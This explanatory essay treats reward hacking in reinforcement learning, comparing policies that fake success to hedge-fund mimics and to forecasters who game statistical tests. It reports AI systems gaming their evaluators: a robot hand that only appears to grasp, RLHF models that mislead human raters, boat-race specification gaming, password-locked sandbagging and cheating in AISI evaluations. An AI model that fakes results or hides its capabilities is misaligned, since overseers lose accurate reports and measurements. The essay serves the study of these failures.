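# Reward proxies and gaming: when a learned policy matches the reward of a capable one without the capability

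## What it means to earn the reward without the skill

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers can seldom score what they care about directly, so they score a sign of it, such as a passed test or a judge's approval. A system can then learn to produce the sign without the skill it usually indicates.

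A well-known early case dates from June 2017, when two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, published a joint method for training systems on human judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach behaviour that people recognise easily but find hard to specify, such as a backflip. In their method a person watches two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores that the network gives to the two clips, the method takes the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to be

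exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

so a clip with a much higher total should almost always win. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot to raise the predicted score, while fresh comparisons keep correcting the network. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the method, also describes a failure. A robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects, but it instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, a ball in the accompanying animation, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". Evaluators approved because they had trouble judging depth in the image. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could see how far away things were.

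Something similar happened with language models trained on human approval, a practice known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people typically three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Raters with more time might catch more errors, so the result may not apply to slower evaluation. But large-scale training tends to rely on quick judgments because slow ones are expensive.

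### Policies, rewards and verifiers

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs or actions, and training changes this rule. The robot hand's policy turns observations into movements, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into a response. The *intended reward* is the score a policy would get if someone could measure its real performance on the task, and the *proxy reward* is the score it gets in training. For the robot hand, the intended reward was for holding the ball, and the proxy was the reward model's prediction of what an evaluator would approve.

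*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards with contracts and argues that a gap between the reward as written and the behavior its designer wants is normal, rather than a drafting mistake. A promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if the peas arrive rotten. People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot foresee every case, because drafting is costly, and because courts cannot verify some facts. Reward designers leave gaps for closely similar reasons.

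An incomplete proxy may still be safe to train on. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would value these at 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preferences in this way. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is very hard to avoid. When every policy that chooses its actions with some randomness is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward.

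The *verifier* is the program, model or person that decides whether an output earns the reward. Training with an automatic pass-or-fail check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and developers use it widely for mathematics and programming. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues argue in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) that the verifier is exact in those two fields and only a proxy elsewhere, where it may be a rubric, a learned judge or a hand-written checker. This seems too generous for code, because a program may pass every available test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out, as Moya, Thornley and Lin point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) starts from the same premise. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite Rajan's finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, accept an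 incorrect patch.

Moya and colleagues consider a verifier that gives a reward of 1 to an accepted response and 0 to a rejected one. Training then maximises the average probability of acceptance, which is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a wrong response that the verifier accepts. The objective depends only on this sum, so a policy that trades some of one part for an equal amount of the other scores the same. A rising score is therefore ambiguous. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a mixture of real improvement and growing exploitation of the verifier's errors, and measuring how much there is of each requires a stronger check than the training verifier.

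*Faking* means submitting something built to be accepted on a task the policy has not solved. The term does not imply intent. The robot hand moved in ways that had scored well, without any model of its evaluators. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise uses "cheating" for shortcuts by current systems that are out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. A *mimic* is a weak policy or an unskilled person that produces the rewarded signs of skill.

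### Missing skill, unused skill and other aims

When a system doesn't behave as its designers wanted, it may be unable to do the task, able to do it but not doing it, or pursuing a different goal. Writers often fail to distinguish these causes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mentions a student who copies the right homework answers from a classmate instead of learning the material. The student earns the mark but still lacks the skill to do the exercises.

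A policy is *sandbagging* when it has a skill but hides it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies this with models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password, which lets researchers confirm that the models have the skill even when they hide it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define an AI as misaligned whenever the reward that guides its behaviour differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. This definition is broad enough to include the robot hand. The boat-racing game that Krakovna and colleagues describe may be a cleaner case. The designers rewarded the policy for hitting green blocks along the track, and it went round in circles hitting the same ones. Its score doesn't show whether it could have finished the race. Perhaps it could steer well, but the reward favoured circling.

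This section covers policies that lack the skill, as distinct from those that withhold it or aim it at the wrong target. Imagining that a perfect verifier replaced the existing one helps separate these cases. A policy that has the skill could start succeeding as soon as something induced it to, but one without it would keep failing until it learned something new. Sandbagging also causes a system's capability to be underestimated, while faking causes it to be overestimated.

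### Hidden types, hidden actions

Economists have long studied the same problem between people. A *principal* pays an *agent* to do something but cannot observe everything that affects the result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the standard distinction between hidden information and hidden action. With hidden information, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, which leads to adverse selection. With hidden action, also called moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does.

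A customer who hires a plumber can't see whether he ever learned the trade, which is his hidden *type*, or whether he soldered the joint behind the wall or wrapped it in tape, which is a hidden *action*. Even a good plumber might use tape when he is in a hurry. Paying by results can make a skilled plumber take more care, but it can't teach an untrained one to solder in time for the job. In reinforcement learning, the type is the range of tasks a policy can solve, and the action is what it submits on a given task, either a genuine attempt or a fake. Unlike paying a plumber by results, training a policy can change its type. Whether it does depends partly on how much more reward a real solution gets than a fake.

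*Pooling* is an outcome in which weak and strong types earn the same reward or look the same. For example, if one person knows the rules of the road and another has memorised the answer sheet, both can get full marks on a written driving test, and the examiner can't tell them apart by their marks. *Separation* is an outcome in which the two types behave differently, as when both people drive on a busy street and the examiner can see which one knows the rules.

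*Screening* means designing payments so that agents reveal their type by what they accept or choose. Suppose a publisher who reads no Finnish needs a translator. She can offer a choice between a modest flat fee and double that fee, payable only if a Finnish reader approves the text. A good translator will usually take the double fee, while a bluffer who plans to rely on a dictionary does better with the flat one. But if the Finnish reader is careless, the bluffer will take the double fee too, and the choice will no longer tell the publisher who is skilled. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a more drastic arrangement, in which the principal sells the whole project to the agent for a lump sum and the agent keeps whatever it yields, so a bluffer bears the loss if his work fails. In theory this gives the agent exactly the right incentive, provided that he is indifferent to risk and has the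 money.

How much of this applies to machines is debatable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves doubt that one should picture a machine bargaining with its designer over its reward as people bargain over contract terms. A policy in training doesn't choose from a menu of contracts or turn down offers. Instead, the training procedure makes higher-reward behaviour more frequent, so a penalty for rejected answers or an option to abstain can have some of the same effect as a menu.

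### One hundred tasks

A small example with invented numbers shows how far pooling can go. Of 100 tasks, the strong policy can solve 80 and the weak policy 20. The verifier accepts every correct solution, a simplification that Moya and colleagues also make. Each accepted submission earns a reward of 1, and each rejected one earns 0 with no further penalty. On any task it cannot solve, a policy may submit a fake, which the verifier accepts with probability a = 0.75.

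If neither policy fakes, they earn 80 and 20, and the proxy reward equals the intended one. If only the weak policy fakes, it submits 80 fakes, of which 60 pass on average, so its total rises to 80 and the two policies pool at the same reward. If the strong policy also fakes the 20 tasks it cannot solve, it gains another 15 on average and reaches 95. The reward gap is then only 15, although the strong policy solves 60 more tasks. The strong policy earns 1 for each of those 60 tasks, and the weak policy earns 0.75 on average by faking them, so they differ by only 0.25 per task.

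The acceptance rate can also change. If training improves the weak policy's fakes until the verifier accepts them with probability 0.9375, then 75 of the 80 pass and the policy also earns 95.

| Who fakes | Strong policy earns | Weak policy earns | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Weak only, at 0.75 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Both, at 0.75 | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Both, strong at 0.75 and weak at 0.9375 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

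These figures are averages. If the verifier's errors are independent from task to task, the weak policy's score over 100 tasks at a = 0.75 varies around 80 with a standard deviation of about 4, so a gap of 15 would normally still be visible. If the average gap is zero, the average score would not distinguish the policies however many tasks one added.

Equal reward totals also hide large differences in the share of accepted answers that are correct. When both policies fake at a rate of 0.75, about 84% of the strong policy's accepted answers are correct (80 of 95), against 25% of the weak policy's (20 of 80). Someone using the accepted answers would quickly notice the difference if they could check them in a way the verifier couldn't.

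The tie at 80 is a boundary case for the definition of hackability that Skalse and colleagues give. Their definition requires the proxy to reverse the true order of two policies, and here the proxy only scores them equally, so this pair would not count. At any acceptance rate above 0.75, the order reverses, and a weak policy that fakes scores higher than a strong one that does not. At 0.9375, the weak policy scores 95 and the strong one 80.

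The weak policy may become the better faker because it fails four times as often, which gives training four times as many occasions to reward a fake. But Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. In its cybersecurity evaluations, AISI observed cheating attempts from every model it tested, with no clear trend as capability rose, though some attempts may not have succeeded. In the example, the weak policy's faking matters more to the scores. If the strong policy were the one to reach 0.9375 while the weak one stayed at 0.75, the totals would be 98.75 and 80, and the visible gap would grow only from 15 to 18.75.

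## Why a track record cannot separate skilled fund managers from mimics

The publisher in the translation example could deter a bluffer because a Finnish reader would probably catch him. Hedge fund investors often have nobody who can do the same. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools, and many keep their trading strategies secret and report only audited gains and losses. Investors pay the manager based on those reports, commonly under a "two and twenty" contract, which gives the manager 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark such as the yield on government bonds. Investors want to pay for the ability to beat the benchmark on average, but they can't see that ability, so the reported return serves as a proxy reward.

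In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007, revised 2008), Foster and Young asked whether any fee contract could attract skilled managers and keep out unskilled ones. They concluded that changing the fees wouldn't be enough if investors see only returns, because a manager with no skill can reproduce a skilled manager's returns for years without knowing how the skilled one earns them.

### Copying a record

Let x be the factor by which a manager multiplies the benchmark's growth in a given year. If the benchmark turns $1 into $1.05 and x is 1.10, the fund turns $1 into $1.155. A manager has no skill if, whatever happened in earlier years, none of his strategies gives x an expected value above 1. He can still beat the benchmark in some years by luck. A skilled manager of level α achieves x = 1 + α every year with certainty. No real manager is that reliable, but a mimic can copy even this manager's returns.

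He does it by selling insurance against a rare event. Suppose he runs $100 million and wants to report an excess return of 10%. He picks an event with a 1 in 11 chance of happening, such as a sharp fall in a share index by a certain date. He sells options that pay their holders $110 million in total if it happens and nothing otherwise. At a fair price these bring in $10 million, so the fund holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay the holders. Ten times in eleven the event doesn't happen, and the manager reports the premium as a 10% return. Otherwise, the fund pays everything it has to the holders and is wiped out. On average the fund ends up worth $100 million, so the manager has added no value.

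The same steps work for any target. Take a fund worth w, and options that sell for v and pay $1 each if the event happens. A manager who sells q of them can cover them all when w + vq = q, so q = w / (1 − v). He chooses the event so that v = 1 − 1/x, which makes q equal to xw. If the event doesn't happen he keeps xw, and at a fair price the chance of this is 1 − v, or 1/x. He repeats the trade each year with a new event. His chance of producing the whole sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is therefore at least 1/P, where

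P = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ.

A mimic's chance of growing a fund P times as much as the benchmark can be higher than 1/P because Foster and Young assume that shares tend to outgrow risk-free interest. Under that assumption, someone who insures others against a fall in shares collects more than they pay out on average. At exactly fair prices, the mimic's fund could not outgrow the benchmark on average, so by Markov's inequality its chance of growing P times as much would be at most 1/P.

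Foster and Young's March 2008 revision gives the chance that a mimic's fund survives for various lengths of time:

| Excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Asking for daily reports instead of annual ones wouldn't change these figures. The mimic would take a much smaller risk each day, and over a year the daily risks would combine into the same chance of collapse.

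A clean record is weak evidence of skill. After ten years at 10%, a skilled manager is certain to have a clean record and a mimic has one with probability 0.386, so the record multiplies the odds that a manager is skilled by about 2.6. If one manager in ten is skilled and all the others mimic, only about 22% of the managers with clean records are skilled. The weak policy in the hundred-task example was easier to catch in one respect, because its fakes failed one at a time, while a mimic's losses all come at once, possibly after he has retired.

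Foster and Young adapted the idea from the mathematician David Gale, who used "strategy-stealing" to analyse a board game called Chomp. Gale showed that the first player must have a winning strategy, because if the second player had one, the first could steal it. He couldn't say what the winning strategy was. A mimic fund manager copies a skilled manager's results without the strategy that produced them, and he needn't be dishonest to do so. A manager who sincerely believes that he can outsmart the market may sell the same insurance and leave his investors with the same losses.

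Real managers would probably use a less transparent strategy. Foster and Young cite Andrew Lo's 2001 example of a fund that repeatedly insures others against falls of more than about 7% in the S&P 500 share index. They also cite Agarwal and Naik's finding that many share-based hedge funds have returns resembling those of this strategy, though the resemblance doesn't show that the managers intend it. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, cite UBS's account of its losses, in which the bank told shareholders in 2008 that its pay structure had not effectively distinguished returns from skill from returns that depended on cheap funding.

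### What the mimic earns

Foster and Young define a manager's *take* as his expected fee divided by the return he can be expected to deliver. They prove that under any contract that never requires the manager to pay anything back, a mimic's take is at least as high as that of the skilled manager he copies.

Suppose the benchmark grows by a factor of y in some year, and the contract pays a fee φ for a return of xy. The skilled manager earns φ/(xy) per dollar of fund value. The mimic receives the fee with probability 1/x, so his expected fee is φ/x, while his fund grows by a factor of only y on average. Investors therefore also pay the mimic φ/(xy) per dollar of expected fund value, although they could have had the benchmark return without him.

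The skilled manager still earns more in dollars than the mimic because his fund really grows. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund over ten years, with bonds yielding 5% and an excess return of 10%, so the fund grows by 15.5% a year before fees. A two-and-twenty fee takes about 4.4 cents per dollar each year. The mimic has a 1/1.1¹⁰ chance, or about 38.6%, of surviving all ten years, but he collects fees until he fails. Foster and Young put his expected earnings somewhat above $40 million, compared with more than $80 million for the skilled manager.

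The second figure is a little too high. The calculation takes 4.4% of the fund's value at the end of each year, but the paper's own fee formula takes 4.4% of the value at the start. Correcting this gives about $42 million for the mimic and $74 million for the skilled manager, so the mimic does slightly better by comparison than the paper suggests.

These totals leave out new investors. Until his fund collapses, a mimic attracts as much new money as a skilled manager with the same record. Skilled managers may also use the mimics' trick to pad their real returns. The theorem doesn't predict how many managers will mimic, but Foster and Young worry about a "lemons" market, George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and the bad drive out the good. Mimic funds cost little to set up and can earn their managers a great deal. If enough of these funds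 enter the market and fail, investors may withdraw from skilled managers as well.

### Four ways to change the contract

Under a *high-water mark*, a manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, so he cannot earn a second bonus for recovering old losses. This does not affect a mimic who keeps the fund in bonds and sells a little insurance, because his fund rises every year until it collapses.

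Investors could instead hold back the 20% bonus until the fund closes. If the mimic's fund lasts ten years, it grows to $352 million after management fees, and his bonus is

0.20 × (1.1¹⁰ − 1) × 0.98⁹ × 1.05¹⁰ × $100 million = $43.3 million.

Foster and Young call this his expected bonus, but the formula gives the bonus he receives if the fund survives. The fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving, so his expected bonus is about $16.7 million. He also expects about $24 million in management fees along the way, for a total of nearly $41 million. Deferral therefore costs him only about $1 million of the $42 million he expected before. Waiting makes a collapse more likely but also makes the fund larger if it survives, and the two effects largely cancel for a patient manager who doesn't mind risk.

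A third possibility is to make the manager put his own money in the fund. Let s be his share of the fund and B the total fee per dollar for a record with product P. All amounts are measured relative to the benchmark. The skilled manager ends up with sP + (1 − s)B. The mimic is making a fair bet, so his stake is still worth s on average, and he receives the fee with probability 1/P. He therefore expects s + (1 − s)B/P, which is 1/P of what the skilled manager gets, the same ratio as with no stake. The manager may also be able to cancel his exposure by making the opposite trades privately.

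The last remedy, which Foster and Young consider the best in theory, is a penalty for poor returns. An investor can't collect a penalty from a manager who has no money left, so the manager must put the largest possible penalty, D, in escrow until the contract ends. Suppose the escrow account earns the benchmark return.

A skilled manager who signs ends up with D + B. If he refuses, he can invest D himself and turn it into DP. He therefore signs only if

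D + B > DP, or B > D(P − 1).

The mimic has no such use for his money. He receives B with probability 1/P and at worst loses D with probability 1 − 1/P, so he signs if

B/P > D(1 − 1/P).

Multiplying both sides by P gives B > D(P − 1), the same condition as before. Any penalty large enough to deter a risk-neutral mimic also deters the skilled manager whose record he copies.

For example, with a deposit of $10 million and ten years at 10%, both managers need a fee of more than about $15.9 million to make the deposit worthwhile. The skilled manager could have earned that much by investing the deposit himself. The mimic has a 61.4% chance of losing the $10 million, which is an expected loss of about $6.1 million. A 38.6% chance of a $15.9 million fee would offset that loss.

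The September 2008 working paper examines the four remedies above. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, extends the result to clawbacks, which let investors recover bonuses after later losses. It also derives bounds on how much of the skilled managers' fees mimics can capture, and concludes that no compensation mechanism can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their returns alone. Its finding that deferral and clawbacks fail applies when managers' positions and strategies are secret.

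The article contrasts this with performance measures, some of which managers cannot manipulate. One reason may be that the designer of a measure can score a collapsed fund as low as they like, while the penalty under a contract is limited to what the manager has put down.

### When the argument fails

The escrow result depends heavily on what the skilled manager could do with his deposit. Some trading strategies work only at large scale, and others stop working when too much money follows them. If he could earn only the benchmark return on his own $10 million, he would accept any positive fee. A mimic offered a fee of $10 million would expect to lose about $2.3 million, so a penalty would separate them easily. A policy in training has no deposit to invest elsewhere, so this part of the argument doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning.

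The deposit has this effect only if it is kept outside the fund. A skilled manager's money would grow inside the fund, but the deposit would then be an equity stake, and the mimic would no longer expect to lose anything on it.

The argument also assumes that managers are indifferent to risk. Many people would refuse a 61% chance of ruin even at favourable odds. Foster and Young reply that a cautious mimic could start several apparently unrelated funds and make independent bets in each, so that his total earnings would be close to the average. This could work for someone who can raise money many times under different names, but it seems hard for an ordinary manager with one fund and a reputation. Lagziel and Lehrer (2018), in *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism*, note that if managers are risk-averse, an investor can drive out the unskilled by requiring managers to invest their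 own money alongside hers. An equity stake may therefore deter many real mimics, even though it fails against a risk-neutral one.

The mimic also needs to be free to trade options. Investors could forbid this, or close a fund once its losses reach a set limit. Some funds in China and the United States use a related arrangement called first-loss capital. *First-Loss Capital* explains that the manager's own money absorbs losses before the investors' money does, and in return the manager takes a larger share of the profits, perhaps 40% instead of 20%.

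If investors can always leave before the manager's money runs out, a mimic who makes a fair bet bears the whole loss but receives only part of the gain, so he loses on average, ignoring any management fee. But investors have no time to leave if an option wipes out the fund overnight. A known screening result of this kind therefore depends on closer monitoring of the fund and on limits to how far its assets can move, as Lagziel and Lehrer point out.

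Foster and Young suggest that skilled managers distinguish themselves by showing investors more than returns. They would disclose their strategies and give verifiable information about the risks they take. An investor who saw that a fund had sold $110 million of insurance would not mistake the premium for skill. Spotting such a position may be harder in practice, because a manager can split or disguise it. In their March 2008 revision, Foster and Young warn that it is extremely hard to design a measure of risk that managers can't get around with derivatives.

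Not every skilled manager would volunteer to disclose more. *Transparency and Talent Allocation in Money Management* presents a model in which moderately skilled managers may choose transparent funds, which unskilled managers avoid for fear of being fired quickly. The most skilled managers stay in opaque funds, and the unskilled join them. Choosing an opaque fund therefore isn't a sign of low skill, and investors in one still can't tell whether their manager is skilled.

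### Contracts that came later

Some later contracts are said to solve the problem, but they don't all have the same goal. Foster and Young distinguish *separation*, which means telling skilled managers from unskilled ones, from *alignment*, which means giving a manager reasons to act in his investors' interests. A contract can improve alignment without achieving separation.

Makarov and Plantin mainly address how to align a manager's incentives with her investors' interests. In their model, investors learn about her skill from her returns, and she can secretly gamble to improve her reputation. If a better reputation brings in disproportionately more money, a fair bet on her reputation raises her expected pay. She then does best by taking hidden risks of rare, large losses, much as the mimic does. High-water marks prevent this gambling if investors don't add or withdraw money in response to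 her results, but generally fail if they do.

Makarov and Plantin propose a long-term contract whose payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance. Gambling can mislead investors for a while, but its effect fades as her true skill becomes clear, so delaying pay long enough can remove the incentive to gamble. This is more flexible than deferring every bonus for ten years. The contract gives a manager whose skill is still uncertain a reason not to gamble, but it doesn't refute Foster and Young's theorem, which concerns a mimic who has no better option.

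Even skilled managers may gamble if they compete for investors' money. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2018) describes an investor who gives additional funds to whichever of two firms earns more. Each firm can buy a bond that always pays 5%, or one that pays 5.1% with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The second bond pays only 3.06% on average, but it beats the first 60% of the time, and in equilibrium both firms choose it. The paper proves that an investor can find an optimal bonus plan for any particular market, but that the only plan optimal in every market ignores the firms' results.

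The transferable deposits that Lagziel and Lehrer propose do achieve separation, and they rely only on returns and deposits. The difference is that each manager's pay also depends on his rival's performance. Two managers each put down a deposit C, and the investor divides the pooled deposits according to their returns. If a manager turns each dollar into r₁ and his rival turns it into r₂, he gets back

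C × (1 + (r₁ − r₂)/2).

The skilled manager gives up more by leaving his deposit idle, but on average he also wins part of his rival's. These effects balance, so the scheme costs both managers the same on average. Each also receives a small share of the money he manages, which is worth more to the skilled manager because his fund grows more. The investor can therefore set C so that the cost is more than the unskilled manager's fee but less than the skilled one's.

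In the paper's example, the skilled manager always earns 5%, while the mimic matches that return with probability 1/1.05 and otherwise loses everything. The fee is 0.5% of the final fund, and the deposit is 20.5% of the money each manages. If each managed $100 million, the skilled manager would expect to gain $12,500 by taking part against the mimic, who would expect to lose the same amount. The mimic therefore stays out, and the skilled manager runs the whole $200 million with no deposit.

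The published claim that returns alone can't separate managers thus holds for contracts that pay each manager on his own returns, but not for every contract that compares managers. In this example, though, the deposit has to fall in a narrow range, between 20% and 21% of the money each manages, and an investor who doesn't know the managers' abilities can't calculate that range. Lagziel and Lehrer suggest an auction to find the deposit.

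They also assume that no manager can more than double his money in one period. Without that limit, two managers might take opposite sides of an option that more than doubles one fund and wipes out the other. Then, whatever deposit the investor sets, there is an equilibrium in which the weaker manager takes part, even if the better one wins more often.

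## Forecasting tests that the ignorant can pass, and contracts they may refuse

Investors in a hedge fund see only what the manager earned. A forecaster reveals more, because he states the probability of an event in advance and anyone can later compare it with the outcome. Even so, an ignorant forecaster can pass many of the tests that statisticians have proposed if he knows which test he faces.

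The usual test is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when he forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage he uses. Let c be his forecast on a given day, and let r be the share of days with that same forecast on which it rained. His calibration score is the average of (c − r)² over all days, and a score near zero means he is well calibrated.

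A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second. The same difference matters when developers reward language models for the confidence they state. But a Brier score of 0.25 doesn't prove ignorance, because even the best forecaster could expect to do no better if the weather were a daily coin toss.

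### Passing by tossing coins

A forecaster who says 50% every day needs to know how often it rains to be calibrated. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. The paper treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature that picks the weather.

If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an adversary who controls the weather can work out each day's forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses the actual frequency by at least 50 percentage points, so the calibration score never falls below 0.25. But if the forecaster picks his percentage partly at random, the adversary must choose the weather without knowing the forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can then bring his forecasts as close as he likes to the actual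 frequencies, whatever the adversary does.

One proof uses the minimax theorem, which implies that in a game where one player's loss is the other's gain and both may randomize, neither player is worse off for committing to a strategy first. Here the number of days is fixed, and the forecaster chooses from a finite list of percentages. If Nature had to commit first, he could calculate each day's chance of rain from her strategy and announce the nearest percentage on his list. Over many days his calibration score would almost certainly be small. By the theorem, he can do as well on average when he commits first, using a randomized rule that works against any weather.

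This proves that a rule exists but doesn't provide one. In one fairly simple rule, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each, which is the number of rainy days on which he announced it minus the number expected if that forecast were right. Suppose the tally for 40% is +3, meaning that it rained on three more of those days than expected, and the tally for 50% is −1. He announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. If it rains, either the 40% tally worsens to +3.6 or the 50% tally improves to −0.5, depending on which he announced. If it stays dry, either the 40% tally improves to +2.6 or the 50% tally worsens to −1.5. The sum of the two squared tallies is 10 before the forecast, and on average it increases by only about 0.43 if the day is rainy and 0.38 if it is dry.

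He can always find either two neighbouring percentages like these or one with a tally of exactly zero, which he then announces, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days or more than 100%. In the long run the tallies stay small relative to the number of days, apart from an error from the coarse list of percentages, which a finer list shrinks. The forecaster does this using only his own past record, without looking at the sky.

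Adding more calibration tests doesn't help much. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster can pass countably many of them at once. These can include every test that a computer could carry out, but then no computer could produce the forecasts.

### Any test, any contract

Calibration might just be a bad test, so Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni asked what a better one could do. In their set-up, Bob claims to be an expert and hands Alice a theory that gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. Alice has already announced which sequences would make her reject each theory. Her test must rarely reject the true theory, or it would turn away real experts.

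Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of this kind that Bob can't be sure of passing, because some sequences of outcomes will expose him however he randomizes. But Alice may have to wait a long time for that. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008, published 2009) proves that if Bob may announce any theory, he can choose a number of periods in advance and, with high probability, avoid rejection for that long under any test that seldom rejects the truth. If Alice has 10,000 days of data, for example, he can prepare for that many days and will probably not be rejected.

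The proof again uses the minimax theorem. If Bob knew the true theory, he would pass by announcing it, so he has a good reply to every choice Nature could make. The theorem then implies that he has a single randomized strategy that does nearly as well against all of them.

Bob does have to know the test. If he and Alice choose at the same time, the game between them may have no stable solution. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two periods and a very strict test, which is only required to pass the true theory with probability 3/8. Bob can pass with a probability close to 3/8 in the worst case if he foresees Alice's test, but she can hold him to 1/4 if she foresees his strategy. Keeping the test secret therefore gives Alice some protection, but picking it at random doesn't help if Bob knows the probabilities she uses.

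Contracts that pay for forecasts screen out uninformed forecasters no better than pass-fail tests do. In *Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007), Alice pays or charges Bob according to the probability he announces and the outcome. The assumptions favour her. She is willing to pay a lot, an informed Bob always reports honestly, and an uninformed Bob is so cautious that he signs only if he expects to gain under every possible true probability.

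One of their contracts looks like it should work. Bob announces a probability p for some event, and his payments are as follows.

| Bob announces | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| p below 50% | (1 − p)² − 1.4 | p² + 1.1 |
| p of 50% or more | (1 − p)² + 1.1 | p² − 1.4 |

If Bob knows the true probability, he can expect to gain at least 0.1 by announcing it. Without that knowledge, he risks a loss whichever single number he commits to. Announcing 100%, for example, earns him 1.1 if the event happens but loses him 0.4 if it doesn't.

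Bob can instead toss a fair coin and forecast 100% on heads and 0% on tails. Whether or not the event happens, he has an even chance of receiving 1.1 or paying 0.4, so he expects to gain 0.35 without knowing how likely the event is. Unlike a mimic fund manager, he doesn't need to find an event to bet on in the options market.

Under any contract of this type, if an informed expert can expect a definite gain at every possible probability, then by the minimax theorem there is a random announcement that also gives an uninformed expert an expected gain at every probability. The result also holds with many periods of data, as long as the payments are bounded.

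### Ruling out some theories

These results depend on the set of possible theories being *convex*, meaning that every mixture of two possible theories is also possible.

Suppose Alice knows that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. She tosses it 100 times, accepts the theory "90%" if most tosses are heads, and accepts "10%" if most are tails. An ignorant Bob has to guess, and for at least one of the two coins his chance of passing is no better than about half. Now suppose Alice must also allow for a mixed theory, in which someone chose between the two coins by a fair toss before the test began. Her test must almost always accept this theory when it is true, so it must usually accept it whichever coin is in use. Bob can therefore announce the mixed theory and usually pass without knowing anything about the coin.

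Alice may need to exclude only theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50% too much of the time, as in a test that Olszewski and Sandroni describe. An allowed theory passes if it makes the observed data at least some fixed number of times more probable than a fair coin would. With enough data, a true expert whose theory is allowed will usually pass. Bob can't be confident of passing, because every allowed theory would probably fail on data from a fair coin. So however he randomizes, there is some sequence on which he will probably fail, and the theory that exactly this sequence will occur is allowed.

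This only shows that Bob fails the test under some allowed theory, and he may pass under others. If the restriction excludes the true theory, Alice will also reject an expert who knows it.

In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011) justify ruling out theories by arguing that Alice should care only about experts whose knowledge is valuable to her decisions. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is either 25% or 75%, with the two equally likely. Alice offers Bob 0.40 to name the less likely outcome, and charges him 1 if that outcome occurs. If Bob knows the true chance, he pays the penalty a quarter of the time and gains 0.15 on average. If he doesn't, he can only put the chance of rain at 50%, so he expects to lose 0.10 and refuses.

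The offer would fail if the true chance might also be exactly 50%. Alice would have to pay at least 0.50 to attract an expert who knew the chance was 50%, and at that price the ignorant would sign as well. But this expert would only tell her what she already believed, so she loses little by not attracting him.

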